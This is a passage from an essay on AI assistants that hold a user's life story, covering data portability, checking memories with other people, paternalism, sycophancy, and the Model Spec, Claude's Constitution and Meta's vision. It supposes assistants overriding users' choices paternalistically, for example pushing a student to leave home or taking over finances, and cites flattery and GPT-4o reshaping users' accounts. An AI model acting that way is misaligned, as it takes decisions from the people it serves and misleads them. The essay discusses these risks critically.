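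Portability, the ability to move the record to another provider, protects people from changes they didn't choose. Leuenberger describes how Luka's updates to Replika changed the chatbot's personality and upset many users, some of whom found it heartbreaking. Friends change too, but she points out that both people in a working friendship are invested in it, while a company can alter or shut down a companion without any such attachment. A copy of their chats would have done little for those users, because they had lost the chatbot's way of talking rather than a set of facts.

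The facts matter more for an assistant that keeps someone's life story. A copy that labelled which parts were the woman's words and which were the assistant's guesses would let her move to a competitor without the guesses being treated as facts. But changing providers won't correct any influence that competing models share, and a complete file that is easy to move is also easier to steal.

### Checking the story without taking it over

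Dated records and other people can correct both the principal and the assistant. Such records helped the judge in Chail's case. Unlike a companion chatbot, an assistant with access to email could write to the woman's old bandmates itself, but she should decide whom to ask and what to tell them. KIberblick gives an example from the Model Spec of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. The model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues.

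Other people can be wrong too. The drummer may want to spare her feelings, and the family of someone who survived abuse may deny that it happened. An assistant that treated the majority's version as fact would be helping with the narrative gaslighting that Fabry describes. An assistant can instead report what each person remembers and why they might remember it that way.

The larger risk is paternalism. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions deliberately shape people's preferences. Public health campaigns try to change the wish to smoke, and doctors distinguish a patient's autonomous choices from those caused by coercion or illness. Feminist scholars argue that inequality can shape what women want from work and family, so one shouldn't take those wishes at face value. These ideas are reasonable, but an assistant that applied them freely could explain away almost any wish it disagreed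 with. With the student who explains herself through her duties to her parents, an assistant could decide that her devotion was a product of unequal power and keep encouraging her to leave home in the name of her autonomy.

To reduce this risk, the assistant should treat facts and interpretations differently. If the woman says she never played in public, it can show her the concert poster. If she says those years were a waste, it can ask what she means, but it has nothing to correct. It should also help her even if she disagrees with it. If she looks at the poster, says it doesn't matter and asks again for the training fees, it should pay them. This is harder with someone who is losing touch with reality. During one of Elyn Saks's delusions, a good assistant would have told her plainly that her belief was false and urged her to call her doctor. But the delusion wouldn't have entitled it to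 take over her finances or decide whether she belonged at Oxford.

All of this requires an assistant willing to disagree, and users don't always reward that. Kirk and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which people preferred computers that flattered them and that became more like them over time. Training can help, as Anthropic's newer models suggest. OpenAI lets users ask its models to take a particular side. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks users would like to hear.

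An assistant can also disagree out of habit. One that always found fault with its principal's account of herself would be as uninformative as one that always praised it, and could do more harm to someone who already trusted her memory too little. Testing the assistant on several versions of the same story would reveal either habit.

### What the developers say they want

None of the large developers has adopted one of the four rules outright. Their documents contain parts of several.

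OpenAI writes in its announcement of 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models "need to understand human intentions and values" so that they can use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. The company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the Spec and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", in words quoted by Newsroom America. This is broader than the instruction rule, but preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions from a source with the same or higher authority.

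*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI that applies directly to life stories. OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should consider how users might respond if they had more information or more time to think, since "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email", or might see that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". It can raise such points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

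This guidance is very close to the authorship rule, but the outcome follows the instruction rule. The woman's assistant could ask her about the eight years of saving and would then pay for whichever option she chose. The guidance also counts against the story rule, which would let an assistant infer her deeper commitments and act on them without asking. It is harder to apply when she is seventy-eight. She can't reflect on a treatment decision then, and a prediction may be the only way to fill a gap in her instructions.

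Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That criticism fits the angry email, since nearly everyone can see why a user might regret sending it. The Russian's estate is a harder case because reasonable people could disagree about it. OpenAI also says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the Spec describes an aim and not how ChatGPT behaves today.

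Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Claude is meant to balance five things: a person's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally"; the final goals behind a request; unstated standards, such as a preferred programming language; the user's autonomy; and their well-being.

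Autonomy means the user's right to decide "about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. On well-being, Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user", and to do so "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

The bug example suggests that Claude should tell the older Russian what his younger self would have said and then revoke the gift. The five considerations still leave many questions undecided. The woman's final goal might be a secure income or a life with music in it, and her long-term flourishing might depend on which one she pursues. Claude would have to weigh these without a formula. Anthropic prefers judgment to fixed rules because rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw, and it accepts that judgment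 is harder to predict and evaluate. With a life story, the principal may therefore be unable to tell why Claude raised one concern and not another. A record of who wrote what would help her find out.

Meta's statement is much less specific because it is a vision of a product. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), the company imagines an AI that helps people achieve their goals, be better friends and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". People would have "greater agency to improve the world in the directions they choose". PPC Land also quotes a line about letting people direct this power "towards what they value in their own lives". Osmonbekov (2026) reports that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg described the same idea as an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" in every part of life.

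Of the three companies, Meta comes closest to the story rule, because the person someone aspires to be belongs to the part of their story that hasn't happened yet. Designers had this ambition long before chatbots, and *AI-Mediated Self* describes earlier work on products meant to help people become who they wanted to be. But an assistant can influence an aspiration as easily as a memory. GPT-4o's rewritten accounts of stressful events already leaned towards the person each writer hoped to be. An agent that worked for the woman day and night could help her become a nurse, but it could also have given her the idea that she had always wanted to be one.
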